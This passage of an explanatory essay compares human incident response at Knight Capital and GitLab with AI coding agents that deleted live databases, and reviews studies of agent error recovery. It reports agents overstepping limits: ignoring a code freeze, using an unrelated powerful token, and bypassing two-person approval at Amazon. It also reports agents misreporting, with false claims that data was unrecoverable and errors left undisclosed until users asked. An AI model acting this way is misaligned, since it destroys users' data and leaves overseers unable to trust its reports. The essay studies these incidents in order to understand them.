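Allspaw objects that such lists are easy to write after an accident. He argues that a review doesn't guarantee safety, and that a phrase like the SEC rule's "reasonably designed" tends to mean whatever hasn't yet failed. This is a good reason to doubt that one more check would have prevented the accident, because a second technician could have missed the server too. It is a weaker objection to the finding about limits. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, required brokers to block orders that would take them past a preset limit for the whole firm. Knight had no such limit connected to its orders, and that was already true before the accident in August 2012. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an outside consultant to review its controls.

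### Disconnecting as a mitigation

A defender of mitigate-first could reply that Knight chose the wrong mitigation. Disconnecting SMARS would have reduced the harm before anyone knew the cause, and Google lists measures as drastic as dropping traffic wholesale among its first responses to a major outage. On this view, Knight's staff broke the norm by continuing to look for the cause while the orders went out. Bloomberg News reports that they went through eight sets of software before they found it.

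This reply is mostly right, but it depends on how a team has learned the rule, which engineers often state as "restore service first". When a shop's payment page is down, restoring service and reducing harm are the same thing. At Knight, the service was up, and the harm came from leaving it up. The firm said that the trades had hurt none of its customers, so a team that judged by user complaints would have seen little wrong. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the engineers rolled back hoping to keep trading on a version they trusted. If so, they chose a repair that might have kept the service running over a halt that would certainly have stopped the losses from growing. A rule to "reduce harm first" would have favoured the halt.

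Halting would only have limited the damage, because Knight would still have had to sell, at a loss, whatever SMARS had bought by then.

Halts also attract blame. In July 2015 the New York Stock Exchange found a fault in its own systems and deliberately stopped trading for about three hours. Allspaw (2019) recalls that some commentators had condemned Knight for not stopping, while others now mocked the exchange for stopping over an ordinary glitch. He and three colleagues had written to the *New York Times* to praise the halt as a success, because the exchange had accepted a loss of profit and reputation to avoid worse harm. The newspaper rejected their piece and ran one that called the exchange bumbling. A manager who remembers that reaction may wait a few minutes longer before ordering a halt.

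An automatic limit spares people that decision if they have set it well. After Knight's accident, an Industry Working Group proposed that each exchange track and limit every member's total exposure. Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* quotes a speaker at an SEC meeting that October who suggested a kill switch at the exchange, which would halt a broker whose trading volume passed a preset threshold. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012) reports that other experts there supported kill switches but worried about setting them off too easily. A wrongly triggered switch would cut off a healthy broker in the middle of the day.

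SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a trade association's summary, records that the speakers also wanted time for communication and explanation before a switch was triggered. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $51 million during a five-minute phone call. With several thresholds, which the speakers also requested, an exchange could phone a broker when the broker's exposure passed a low threshold and cut it off without further discussion at a higher one.

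## GitLab, 2017: an engineer deletes the wrong database

GitLab makes software that programmers use to store and discuss code, and it runs a public site, GitLab.com. On 31 January 2017, one of its engineers, Yorick Peterse, accidentally deleted the site's live database during a repair. He stopped the deletion within seconds, much faster than the 45 minutes it took to stop Knight's orders, but it was too late to save the data. Of the human cases, his is the closest to that of an AI agent that has just deleted someone's files, because he had caused the damage himself with a single command.

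GitLab described the night ten days later in *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). Its engineers had also kept live notes, which zph copied into *Database Incident* (2017) during the repair.

### A repair that kept stalling

GitLab.com kept its users' accounts, projects and comments in a database on a server called db1. A second server, db2, continuously copied the changes so that it could take over if db1 failed. That evening spammers put the database under heavy load. A background job added to the load by deleting the account of a GitLab employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. At about 22:00 UTC the engineers got an alert that db2 had fallen too far behind. According to GitLab, db1 had already discarded records that db2 still needed, so the engineers had to empty db2 and copy the whole database again.

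Simon Riggs, who helps develop PostgreSQL, the database software GitLab used, wrote in 2ndQuadrant's *Dataloss at GitLab* that db2 was only about 4 GB behind, which is sometimes normal, and that restarting the copying was probably unnecessary. But he was responding to GitLab's first public account, which didn't mention the discarded records. If GitLab was right about those, db2 could not have caught up by itself.

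After an engineer emptied db2, db1 held the only up-to-date copy of the database. The copying tool then hung without printing anything useful. After a few tries, it gave an error that db1 allowed too few connections for copying. Peterse raised the limit, but db1 would not restart until he also lowered another setting, which had caused no trouble for almost a year. The tool then appeared to hang again, but it was working normally. It prints nothing until the main server starts sending data, which can take several minutes. A colleague who knew this wasn't there that night, and GitLab's own instructions didn't mention it.

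Peterse was in the Netherlands, an hour ahead of UTC, and had said at around 23:00 his time that he was about to stop for the night. It was past midnight when he guessed that the tool was failing to start because db2 still had a data directory, though an empty one. He decided to delete the directory, but ran the command on db1 by mistake.

Little on the engineers' screens showed which server they were using. GitLab's *Update PS1 across all hosts to more clearly differentiate between hosts*, a task that came out of the incident, shows Peterse's command prompt as his username followed by "db1", in the same colours on live and test servers. The task proposed red for live servers and yellow for test ones. That probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because db1 and db2 were both live servers and would both have been red. Riggs suggested a better safeguard, running such repairs from a script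 that first checks that it is on the standby server.

### Stopping with 4.5 GB left

Peterse noticed the mistake after a second or two and stopped the deletion at 23:27 UTC. By then, only 4.5 GB of about 310 GB remained. Deleting files is much faster than copying them, because the computer only has to mark their space as free, so even a very alert person could have saved little more. GitLab then took the whole site offline.

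Peterse then told his colleagues in the company's chat rooms. GitLab's chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, recalls the message in Increment's *The benefits of transparency*: "look people, I've made a big mistake, and we have an incident." Peterse wasn't on call that night, and the monitoring alarms paged the on-call engineer several minutes after his message.

He also stopped running the most powerful commands. According to the live notes quoted in *GitLab.com melts down after wrong directory deleted, backups fail* (2017), a report in The Register, it was best for him "not to run anything with sudo any more today". Sudo lets an engineer run a command with an administrator's full powers, which a restore on a live server would normally need, so somebody else had to take over that part. The postmortem refers only to "the engineers involved", and doesn't record who ran the restore or why Peterse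 stepped back. He probably did so because he was tired and frustrated, and had just been wrong about which server he was on.

Peterse stayed to help, though, and could share what he knew without any risk of deleting something else. In the live notes, Sijbrandij asked whether they could undelete the files, and a colleague answered that the command Peterse had used made this impossible. Another colleague wondered whether PostgreSQL, the database software, might still have some of the deleted files open, which can make them recoverable. Peterse replied that PostgreSQL doesn't keep all its files open, so this wouldn't work either.

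### Five places to look for the data

The engineers then went through every other place where the data might be.

| Possible source | What they found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon's online storage | The storage was empty. |
| Snapshots of the database servers' disks | Nobody had switched them on for these servers. |
| The standby server, db2 | An engineer had emptied it earlier that evening. |
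| Automatic daily snapshot for the test system | It worked, but was almost 24 hours old. |
| Snapshot that Peterse had made by hand for the test system | It worked, and was about six hours old. |

The exports had failed because the export program was built for PostgreSQL 9.2, while the database ran version 9.6. Each failure produced an email, but the receiving server rejected these emails because they lacked the required authentication. Staff had not enabled disk snapshots for the database because they assumed the other backups were enough. GitLab found that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them.

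The engineers chose the six-hour-old copy, which existed only by luck. Peterse had made it at about 17:20 that day because he wanted fresh data to test ways of spreading load across several database servers. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost a day of its users' work instead of about six hours.

Restoring it was slow because GitLab had put its test system on cheap disks, which limited how fast anyone could copy the data back. According to the postmortem, copying took around 18 hours, though by the times given there and in the live notes it can't have taken much more than 16. The copy also lacked webhooks, the settings that make GitLab notify other programs when something happens, because GitLab removes them from test data to avoid triggering them by accident. The engineers recovered the webhooks from the original snapshot. They also moved the database's internal counters forward by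 100,000 so that new records wouldn't reuse the numbers of lost ones.

According to GitLab (2017), the site came back at 18:14 UTC on 1 February, nearly 19 hours after the deletion. GitLab estimated that it had permanently lost data affecting at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. The code was safe because GitLab stored it elsewhere, and the company used it to recreate the lost projects in a basic form, without their discussions.

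### What telling colleagues achieved

Peterse had made the best copy himself, but he needed his colleagues to establish that there was nothing better. When the search began, he couldn't work out where the regular backups were stored. One colleague reported that they seemed to be producing files of only a few bytes, and another traced this to the mismatched versions. Restoring the six-hour-old copy meant losing everything users had done since 17:20, so it was worth checking for a newer one first.

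His colleagues also learned that the data on the test system, which engineers would normally feel free to overwrite, was now the most recent copy of the database. According to the live notes, they backed it up at 00:36, before using it for the restore. At 01:18 they also saved what was left on db1, including its log of recent changes. The first backup seems to have delayed the restore by about 20 minutes, because the next step came at 00:55, but this was a small part of an outage of nearly 19 hours. If someone had mixed up two servers again, GitLab would still have had a second copy.

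But telling people straight away couldn't make the disks faster, bring back the lost six hours of data, or repair backups that had been failing unnoticed. The team found a usable copy because Peterse had happened to make one that afternoon. If he hadn't, they would have had to use the daily snapshot and would have lost much more data, however promptly he told them.

### Telling the public

GitLab first said on Twitter only that the site was going offline for emergency database maintenance. It later admitted there that it had accidentally deleted production data, and linked to the engineers' live notes, which had been private until then. It also streamed the repair on YouTube, to up to 5,000 viewers at a time. The company's press statements were more guarded. A spokesperson told The Next Web that GitLab was investigating a "potential data loss" of "peripheral metadata" that would affect less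 than 1% of its users.

Sijbrandij thought that working in public probably hadn't made the repair faster, although he said it really helped that a PostgreSQL expert joined the engineers' calls. He thought the main benefit was that other developers could see how the mistake had happened and so sympathised. One drawback was that some people believed the outage affected everyone who used GitLab's software, when most customers ran it on their own servers and had lost nothing.

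The engineer's colleagues could protect the remaining copy only if they knew about the deletion. The public could do little to help with the repair, but users needed to know which hours of data were missing so that they could re-create their own work.

### If Peterse had kept quiet

This account of how an attempt at silent repair would have gone is inference. Peterse could have hidden only the cause of the outage, not the outage itself, because the alarms went off within minutes. The on-call engineer would have found a database failing after an evening of trouble with spam, and would probably have blamed the spam. An obvious mitigation was to switch the site to db2, but db2 was empty.

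Meanwhile Peterse would have been trying to copy the data back alone, late at night, on a server his colleague was also trying to fix. The copying would have taken until the next afternoon, so he would almost certainly have had to explain himself before it was finished.

The good copy might not have lasted that long. GitLab normally refreshed its test system from the live database at 01:00 UTC every night, and the next refresh was due about an hour and a half after the deletion. Unless somebody stopped it, that job might have replaced the six-hour-old data with the remains of the deleted database. It might instead have failed harmlessly, and the original snapshot might have survived anyway. GitLab doesn't say whether anyone thought of this when they backed up the test data at 00:36, but only people who knew about the deletion had a reason to make that backup.

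An accident at the University of Cambridge, which ran its own copy of GitLab's software, shows how much harm even an hour's confusion can do. The university's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019) says that an engineer testing a way to restore backups hadn't noticed that a programming error had made the live site the default target. The test replaced the live data with a copy almost a day old. Other engineers were dealing with an unrelated surge in load and mistook the first signs of trouble for part of it.

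Cambridge had a much better backup, made about eleven minutes before the data was overwritten. But the team couldn't tell at first whether it dated from before or after the accident, and left the site as it was for fear of losing more data. When they confirmed that the backup was good, about an hour after the accident, they concluded that users would already have begun to restore their own projects. Putting the backup on the live site would have disrupted that work, so the university put the lost data on a second site and asked users to move it across by hand.

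Peterse could tell his colleagues which command he had run, on which server and when, so they never had to work out which copies came from before the deletion. If he had stayed silent, they would have been in the same position as the early responders at Cambridge. Nobody there concealed anything, but the engineer didn't know what the test had done.

### What happened to the engineer

Peterse had as much reason to keep quiet as the nurses and car workers who hid much smaller problems, but speaking up doesn't seem to have harmed his career. He had qualified for promotion to senior developer just before the incident, and GitLab's *How is team-member-1 doing?* (2017) announced that he had been promoted. The company also made a T-shirt for the developers involved in the outage, partly to thank them. Tim Anglade of GitLab declined to blame one person. In Business Insider's *A startup with $25 million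 in funding is in crisis mode*, he called the incident "more than one employee making a mistake", because none of the other backup systems had worked.

Peterse had put his own name in the live notes. When Sijbrandij suggested removing it, Peterse argued that leaving it in was more transparent, but he eventually agreed to take it out. GitLab decided to remove names from such documents in future because other engineers might not want theirs published.

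GitLab also aimed its repairs at the system more than at the person. It considered making the delete command safer, but reasoned that this would guard against only one of many ways to lose data. It concentrated on making recovery easier and on showing engineers which server they were using. It also planned to make somebody responsible for keeping data safe. GitLab now makes a full backup of its databases every hour, sends an alert if one is missing, and regularly practises restoring them.

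Most of the evidence about how GitLab treated Peterse comes from the company, which was proud of its openness and had an interest in looking kind. His own later account, *What it was like working for GitLab*, is a useful check. He calls the deletion the "lowest and scariest moment" of his career. He stayed at the company until December 2021, and he criticises its managers at length over performance, staffing and a later dispute with one of his own managers, but he does not complain about how they treated him after the deletion.

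## AI agents after their own errors: incidents and measurements

Peterse stopped the deletion within seconds, told his colleagues and left the most powerful commands to someone else. AI agents have since deleted live databases too, and have responded in very different ways. In July 2025, one agent wrongly told its user that the data could not be recovered. In April 2026, another explained its deletion at length when its user asked. In July 2026, a third stopped work and reported the damage before anyone asked.

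### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, spent nine days in July 2025 building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from instructions in plain English. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. According to SaaStr, his community's website, he repeated this in eleven warnings in capital letters. After some queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had not realized that his test version and his live application shared a database.

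Accounts differ on whether the agent reported its own error. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes it as reporting itself. In Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin discovered the deletion first and asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission, and the agent fully admitted it. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done. Whether the agent disclosed the deletion before being asked matters because a truthful answer to a direct question helps only a user who already suspects something.

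The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function couldn't help. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which says a rollback covers database changes as well as code, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. SaaStr says the false statement nearly prevented the recovery.

Lemkin called this lying, but ignorance explains it at least as well. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks, so it probably didn't know what was possible. It could have said that it didn't know, but it gave a confident answer to the question that mattered most to Lemkin. A user who believed that answer would have stopped looking for a way to recover the data. When Peterse told a colleague that one recovery idea wouldn't work, he at least gave a reason that others could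 check.

The agent's account of its motives deserves even less trust. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, at Lemkin's request, rated the disaster 95 out of 100. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, whereas the log of its commands records what it did. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statements about the database if he had known better.

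Replit responded within days by separating test databases from live ones and giving the agent access to the missing documentation. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but change nothing. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a real freeze, since users would have to leave that mode to get any work done.

### PocketOS: a deletion meant as a repair

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The fullest first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted the next day.

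The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single command, and nine seconds later the live data was gone.

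The token belonged to Crane, who writes that he had created it to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services and had no idea that it could delete a disk. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the token was on the user's machine but disagrees with Crane about why it was so powerful. According to Crane, every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that Crane could have used, but admits that Railway's sign-up steps made the broadest kind the easiest to choose.

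The mismatch in staging had hurt nobody, so the agent could have left it alone and asked Crane what to do. When he demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted its instructions, which forbade destructive commands in the team's version-control software unless the user requested them, and said that deleting a database was far worse.

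The agent wrote this message after the deletion, at Crane's request, with access to both the rules and the result. The message shows that the agent could apply the rule to the deletion once it knew the result, but not whether it considered the rule beforehand. It is therefore weaker evidence than Crane suggests when he treats it as a confession that the agent had ignored its rules. Crane also doesn't say whether the agent reported the loss before he asked about it.

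Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive. The newest backup he could find was three months old, because Railway kept a volume's regular backups on the volume itself. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms, which were his customers, rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

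Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. As in the Replit case, people believed for a time that they had lost data that still existed. This time they believed it because the host's screens showed no backups and the host had not told them otherwise, and only the host could correct the mistake.

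Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after a person deleted them through its website, in case the person changed their mind. The agent used an older route that skipped this delay. Railway has since applied the delay to both routes.

Abdelwahab also says that, as a general rule, a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. The Detroit car worker who said nothing about a wrong part is one reason to doubt the claim about people, and an incident three months later is a reason to doubt the claim about agents.

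### An agent that stopped and reported

In late July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model, directly to a personal website's live database, which was hosted on Supabase. The developer let the agent run commands and repair the database's structure without asking first. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes what happened next.

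The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. One of Prisma's commands replays all past changes in a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that it empties first. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated list of changes. All 22 tables lost their contents, including the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because the outdated list didn't include them.

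A few minutes later, the agent broke off its routine progress messages and wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. Then, without being asked, it told the developer that the database was destroyed, that it was to blame, and that it had to say so immediately. In effect, the agent followed the factory's stop-the-line norm by halting its work and reporting its own error.

As at GitLab, reporting the error early couldn't bring back the data, but it let the developer choose what to restore and from where. A silent repair might have been worse than the deletion, because a website refilled with invented reviews would have seemed to be working normally. Even before his database disappeared, Lemkin had complained that Replit's agent made up data.

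This is also the least well documented of the three cases. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports, but the story depends on one developer's Reddit post. One of the other reports dates the event to early August, although Antipov had published on 30 July. The stakes were also low, because the developer had partial backups and recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Another user's post, *Critical Bug Report*, is evidence against the idea that newer models admit errors more readily, which the other cases might suggest. It describes Antigravity, Google's coding tool, running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user stopped a command that was failing to connect to a Supabase database, found the database empty, and learned only by asking that the agent had tried to reset a password and deleted everything. The four cases involve different products, permissions and instructions. They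 also became public because somebody was upset enough to write about them, so small errors that an agent quietly fixed would not appear among them.

Prisma says that agents keep wiping live databases and that its next version will therefore have no reset command or shadow database.

### The same error for twelve models

Comparing agents fairly requires giving them the same error in the same situation. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) did this with 12 models. The researchers let ten models attempt tasks in three existing test environments and looked for actions that had wrongly changed stored information. From 1,886 candidates they chose 129 errors and saved the state of the environment just after each one. Of the 129 errors, 38 came from simulated customer service at a phone company and a bank, 37 from scripted sequences of requests, and 54 from AppWorld, a simulated set of personal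 apps.

In one customer-service task, for example, an agent had switched on roaming for the wrong phone line. The system had reported success, so nothing signaled an error. The researchers restored that moment, handed the conversation to another model as if it had been serving the customer all along, and let it continue. Each model faced each of its assigned errors four times, with more help each time. Ten models, which their developers publish for anyone to run, faced all 129 errors. The two hosted models, both from OpenAI, did not do the AppWorld tasks, which brought the total to 5,760 runs.

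A full recovery required the agent to correct the error, damage nothing else and finish the original task. In customer service it also had to obey the company's policy, make no false claims, and tell the customer about the error, either before or after correcting it. Correcting the error without telling the customer counted as a failure. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did best.

| Help given | What the agent learned | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: full recovery | All models: full recovery |
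|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the history of the task | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| Notice | That an earlier action was a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% |
| Location | Which action was the mistake | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| Repair plan | What the action had changed, how to undo it where possible, and when to involve the user | 43% | 27% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol recovered fully in 12 of its 75 runs without help and in 20 with a plan. Some of the errors were impossible to fix, so these rates understate how well the model recovers from fixable ones. Before testing any model, the researchers tried to establish whether each error had a remedy. They demonstrated a remedy for 57 errors, proved that 15 had none, and couldn't determine whether the other 57 had one. Among the 37 customer-service and scripted errors with a known remedy, GPT-6.1-sol recovered fully from 54% when it had a plan. Six of the 12 models still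 recovered fully from fewer than 10%.

The most surprising result is that telling a model it had made a mistake, or even which action was wrong, helped little. An alarm alone would therefore have achieved very little for most of these models. Across all three environments, models corrected 28 errors without help, 33 when they knew which action was wrong, and 151 with a plan.

### Silence, confession and repair

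The models differed most in what they told the customer. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol mentioned the error in 74% of its customer-service runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%. The 74% covers all three levels of help below the plan, and at two of them the model had just read a note about a mistake, so it overstates how often GPT-6.1-sol would notice and report an error unprompted. The notes also make the other models' low rates more striking, because these models often didn't tell the customer about a mistake that had just been pointed out to them.

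Models that told the customer about an error didn't always correct it. When the plan told models to explain the error, six did so in more than 60% of their customer-service runs. One of the six, gpt-oss-20b, acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs and corrected it in none. In 26% of its runs, it made further changes to the thing it had got wrong, such as switching on roaming again for the same line. Dokme and colleagues did not judge whether each of these changes was an error, but GPT-6.1-sol made no such changes.

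When given a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the customer-service errors, but in all ten cases it failed to do what the customer had originally asked. On the scripted tasks, models given a plan corrected the error in 84 runs but later reversed the correction in 13 of them.

Ordinary tests of agents check only whether the agent finished the task, so they miss many errors that the agent leaves in place. In AppWorld, 84 runs passed that check, but the original error was still there in 40 of them. In some cases a duplicate payment remained.

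The study also gives a rough estimate of how many extra model calls it takes to ask permission. The plan told agents to explain the error and ask before correcting it. When GPT-6.1-sol recovered fully, it took a median of 15 model calls with the plan and 11 without it. In the recoveries without the plan, it usually fixed the error first and told the customer afterwards. The comparison isn't exact, since the plan changed more than whether the agent asked, but four extra calls is a small addition when the customer might have objected to the fix.

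Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol seldom asked for the customer's agreement before repairing an error. In a repeat of the test with three attempts at each error, it recovered fully 32 times after learning which action was wrong. Only two of these recoveries would have counted if the researchers had required the customer's agreement first. With a plan, 43 of 44 full recoveries would have counted. Dokme and colleagues didn't require agreement because a correction only gives customers back what they had before. That is reasonable as long as the agent is right about what they had, but the agent at PocketOS was wrong about this.

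For 30 of the scripted tasks, the researchers also checked when it became too late to fix the error. In nine, they could identify the exact moment, and it was always the wrong action itself, so nothing the agent did afterwards could have helped. In another 14, the error was still fixable when the task ended, so the agent could have paused to ask at any point without losing the chance to repair it.

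Some features of the test limit how well its results apply to agents in use. The errors all came from the ten open models, so GPT-6.1-sol was always dealing with another model's mistake presented as its own. It also ran at a low reasoning setting and might have done better at a higher one. An AI judge decided whether an agent had acknowledged the error, and nobody checked those particular judgments by hand.

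### Agents that correct themselves

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, reports much more encouraging results. The study examined 1,259 records of agents using desktop programs and websites, a collection called ReInBench. Two AI models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every one. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors, just over half, without outside help. The rate was 54.8% in desktop tasks and 32.8% on the web.

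Most of these recoveries were quick. Half of those on the desktop took at most two steps, and half of those on the web took at most three. A step is one action, such as a click or some typing. One agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. Other recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps.

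The timing of recoveries suggests how long it is worth waiting for an agent to correct its own error. On the desktop, agents recover from about 55 errors in 100, and at least half of those recoveries, about 27, come within two steps. Of the errors that remain, at most about 27 will be corrected and 45 never will, so the agent has at most about a 38% chance of correcting an error that has lasted more than two steps.

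Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its desktop errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap was about the same on tasks where both models had made errors. All the agents in ReInBench used older models than the best model in SecondChance, so these rates may be out of date.

Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from correcting an error. After correcting one, agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same task, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. The difference could be due to learning, or to some types of error being easy, so that an agent that has fixed one will probably fix the next. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they had corrected every error, compared with 20.6% when they had corrected none and 18.0% when they had corrected only some. Task difficulty could explain the 60.0% rate, since easy tasks would make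 both correcting every error and finishing more likely.

### Why one study finds half and the other almost none

Without help, the models in SecondChance corrected about 2% of errors, and the best of them corrected 21%. Agents in ReInBench recovered from 52%. The definition of recovery seems at first to explain the difference. ReInBench counted an agent as recovered if it removed the local obstacle or found a way round it, even if it didn't finish the task or tell anyone. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of having recognised its error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product.

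But the stricter definition can't explain most of the gap, because the 2% and 21% figures count every corrected error, whether or not the agent told the user and finished the job. Errors that nobody could fix can't explain most of it either, because even among customer-service and scripted errors with a known remedy, nine of the 12 models corrected nothing until they had a plan.

The kind of error probably matters most. An agent that types into the wrong box can see on the next screen that no flights have appeared, and it must deal with the problem before continuing. An agent that changes the wrong customer's phone line gets a message confirming success, and the rest of the task goes smoothly. Many errors in ReInBench obstruct the agent, while those in SecondChance all changed stored information and usually obstructed only the customer. Agents did worse on the web than on the desktop, which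 fits this explanation only if web errors were harder to see or undo. Neither study tested that.

SecondChance also differed from ReInBench in its models and setting. Several of the models in SecondChance are small, and every model had to take over in the middle of a task, usually one that another model had begun, whereas the agents in ReInBench were continuing their own work.

Neither SecondChance nor ReInBench compares agents that halted and called for help with agents that tried to repair the damage at once, which was the choice facing the agents at PocketOS and Supabase. Both studies recorded whether the agent eventually repaired the error, but not how much harm built up in the meantime. All the phone lines and payments in SecondChance were simulated, and a wrong click in ReInBench rarely harmed anyone while the agent worked out what to do.

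Duan and colleagues offer a tool for deciding when a person should intervene. It uses up to five steps of the agent's work, ending with the error, to predict whether the agent will recover alone. Depending on the model, it caught between 59% and 75% of the errors the agent would not correct. About three in ten of its alerts were unnecessary. An unnecessary alert takes up a minute of someone's time, as it does on Toyota's line, but the missed errors would worry anyone responsible for live data. The researchers tested the tool's predictions but did not try intervening.

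### Agents that answer the alarm

Companies also use agents to repair live services, usually after someone else's error. Railway, for instance, has its own agent, separate from the one that deleted PocketOS's database. Abdelwahab explains that it can investigate a failing release and open a pull request, a proposed code change that a person can inspect before accepting, without being asked. Any operation that could destroy data goes into a list of staged changes, which take effect only when the user approves them.

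Railway also lets outside agents such as Cursor work on its systems through a connection with a fixed set of tools. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach, and its access expires after a short time. Abdelwahab writes that an agent therefore can't go rogue. But a few days earlier, Crane had argued that the connection relied on the same all-powerful permissions that had led to the loss of his database. Even if Railway is right about the permissions, they limit only which projects an agent can damage, and an agent can still misjudge what to do in a project it is allowed to work on.

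A limit on an AI agent can fail when the agent has a person's access, as happened at Amazon in 2025. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Kiro, the company's coding agent, was assigned to fix a bug and received an engineer's elevated access. Changes to the live system normally needed two people's approval, but Kiro bypassed this requirement and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Most of the people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent and could not stop it. The outage grew out of a smaller problem, as did the deletion at PocketOS, which began with a login failure.

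Evidence of how often such responders succeed is harder to find than descriptions of their safeguards. Railway says that it continuously tests its agent on real cases, but Abdelwahab gives no success rate. SecondChance offers indirect evidence of what a responder would need. Models in that test barely improved when given the kind of information an engineer gets from an alarm, that something is wrong and perhaps where, but written repair instructions raised the number of corrections fivefold. The comparison is loose because the models were correcting a single wrong change, not an outage. Still, it suggests that a team should write and test its repair procedures before it puts an agent on call.

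Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person doesn't check carefully. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which covers 695 incidents, cites earlier research in which people assigned to check a machine's recommendations came to accept them without much scrutiny. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reports asking the company's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database and set up a new one, leaving an empty disk where there had been about 400 MB of backups. This is one customer's short account, and it leaves unclear whether the agent skipped the review or the customer approved the changes. Somebody who wants a connection to work again could easily approve a list of changes that includes a new database without noticing that it also removes the old disk.

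## What decides between stopping and restoring, and where an AI agent stands

Waiting for a person to approve a repair delays it, and going ahead without approval risks more damage. Factory engineers have studied a version of this choice for decades, asking when it is cheaper to stop the line and repair a defect on the spot than to let the unit go and repair it later. Their models concern car parts, but much the same quantities matter after an agent's error.

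### When stopping a line pays

Shin and Min (1995), in *An analysis of line‐stop strategy in just‐in‐time manufacturing*, compared the expected total cost of two policies. They varied task times at random, so a worker sometimes can't finish within the cycle. Under the line-stop policy, the line waits while workers fix the defect. Under the off-line policy, the line keeps moving, and the plant scraps the defective unit or sends it to a separate repair station. In their computer experiments, stopping the line cost less.

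*Assuring quality at the source with varying worker skills* (Shin and Min, 2008) presents a related model that helps explain why stopping does so well. Each station has one worker, who has a fixed chance of doing the job correctly, of noticing a defect and of repairing it. Suppose a line has ten stations and all three chances are 90%. By the paper's formulas, the off-line policy sends 647 of every 1,000 units to the repair shop, while the line-stop policy scraps only the 86 that workers fail to repair. If every failure costs the same, stopping cuts the total cost of failures by about 87%. Shin and Min also ran 3,200 test problems with varying skills. With workers placed in random order, the average saving was 94% on lines of 10 stations and 83% on lines of 100.

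These savings are probably too high. The formulas include no cost for the time the line is stopped. They also assume that a bad unit reaches a customer under the line-stop policy only if every worker on the line made a defect and missed it, which almost never happens. On the ten-station line, about 88 units in 1,000 would leave with a missed defect if no later worker caught it. Shin and Min note a bias that lowers the savings, because their model covers only part of the workers, space and machines that a repair shop needs.

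Robinson, McClain and Thomas (1990), in *The good, the bad and the ugly*, did count lost output, and used defect rates consistent with those in a real factory. They allowed for faster repairs on the line and for workers who become more careful when defects stop it. Even so, stopping the line often produced fewer units per hour than using a repair shop. The most effective arrangement split the line into segments with small buffers between them, as Toyota does.

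Li and Blumenfeld, two researchers at General Motors, calculated that stopping the line produces more good units per hour when repairs are short, which helps to reconcile these results. They presented this finding in *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines* (2005) and returned to the subject in a journal article, *Quantitative analysis of a transfer production line with Andon* (2006).

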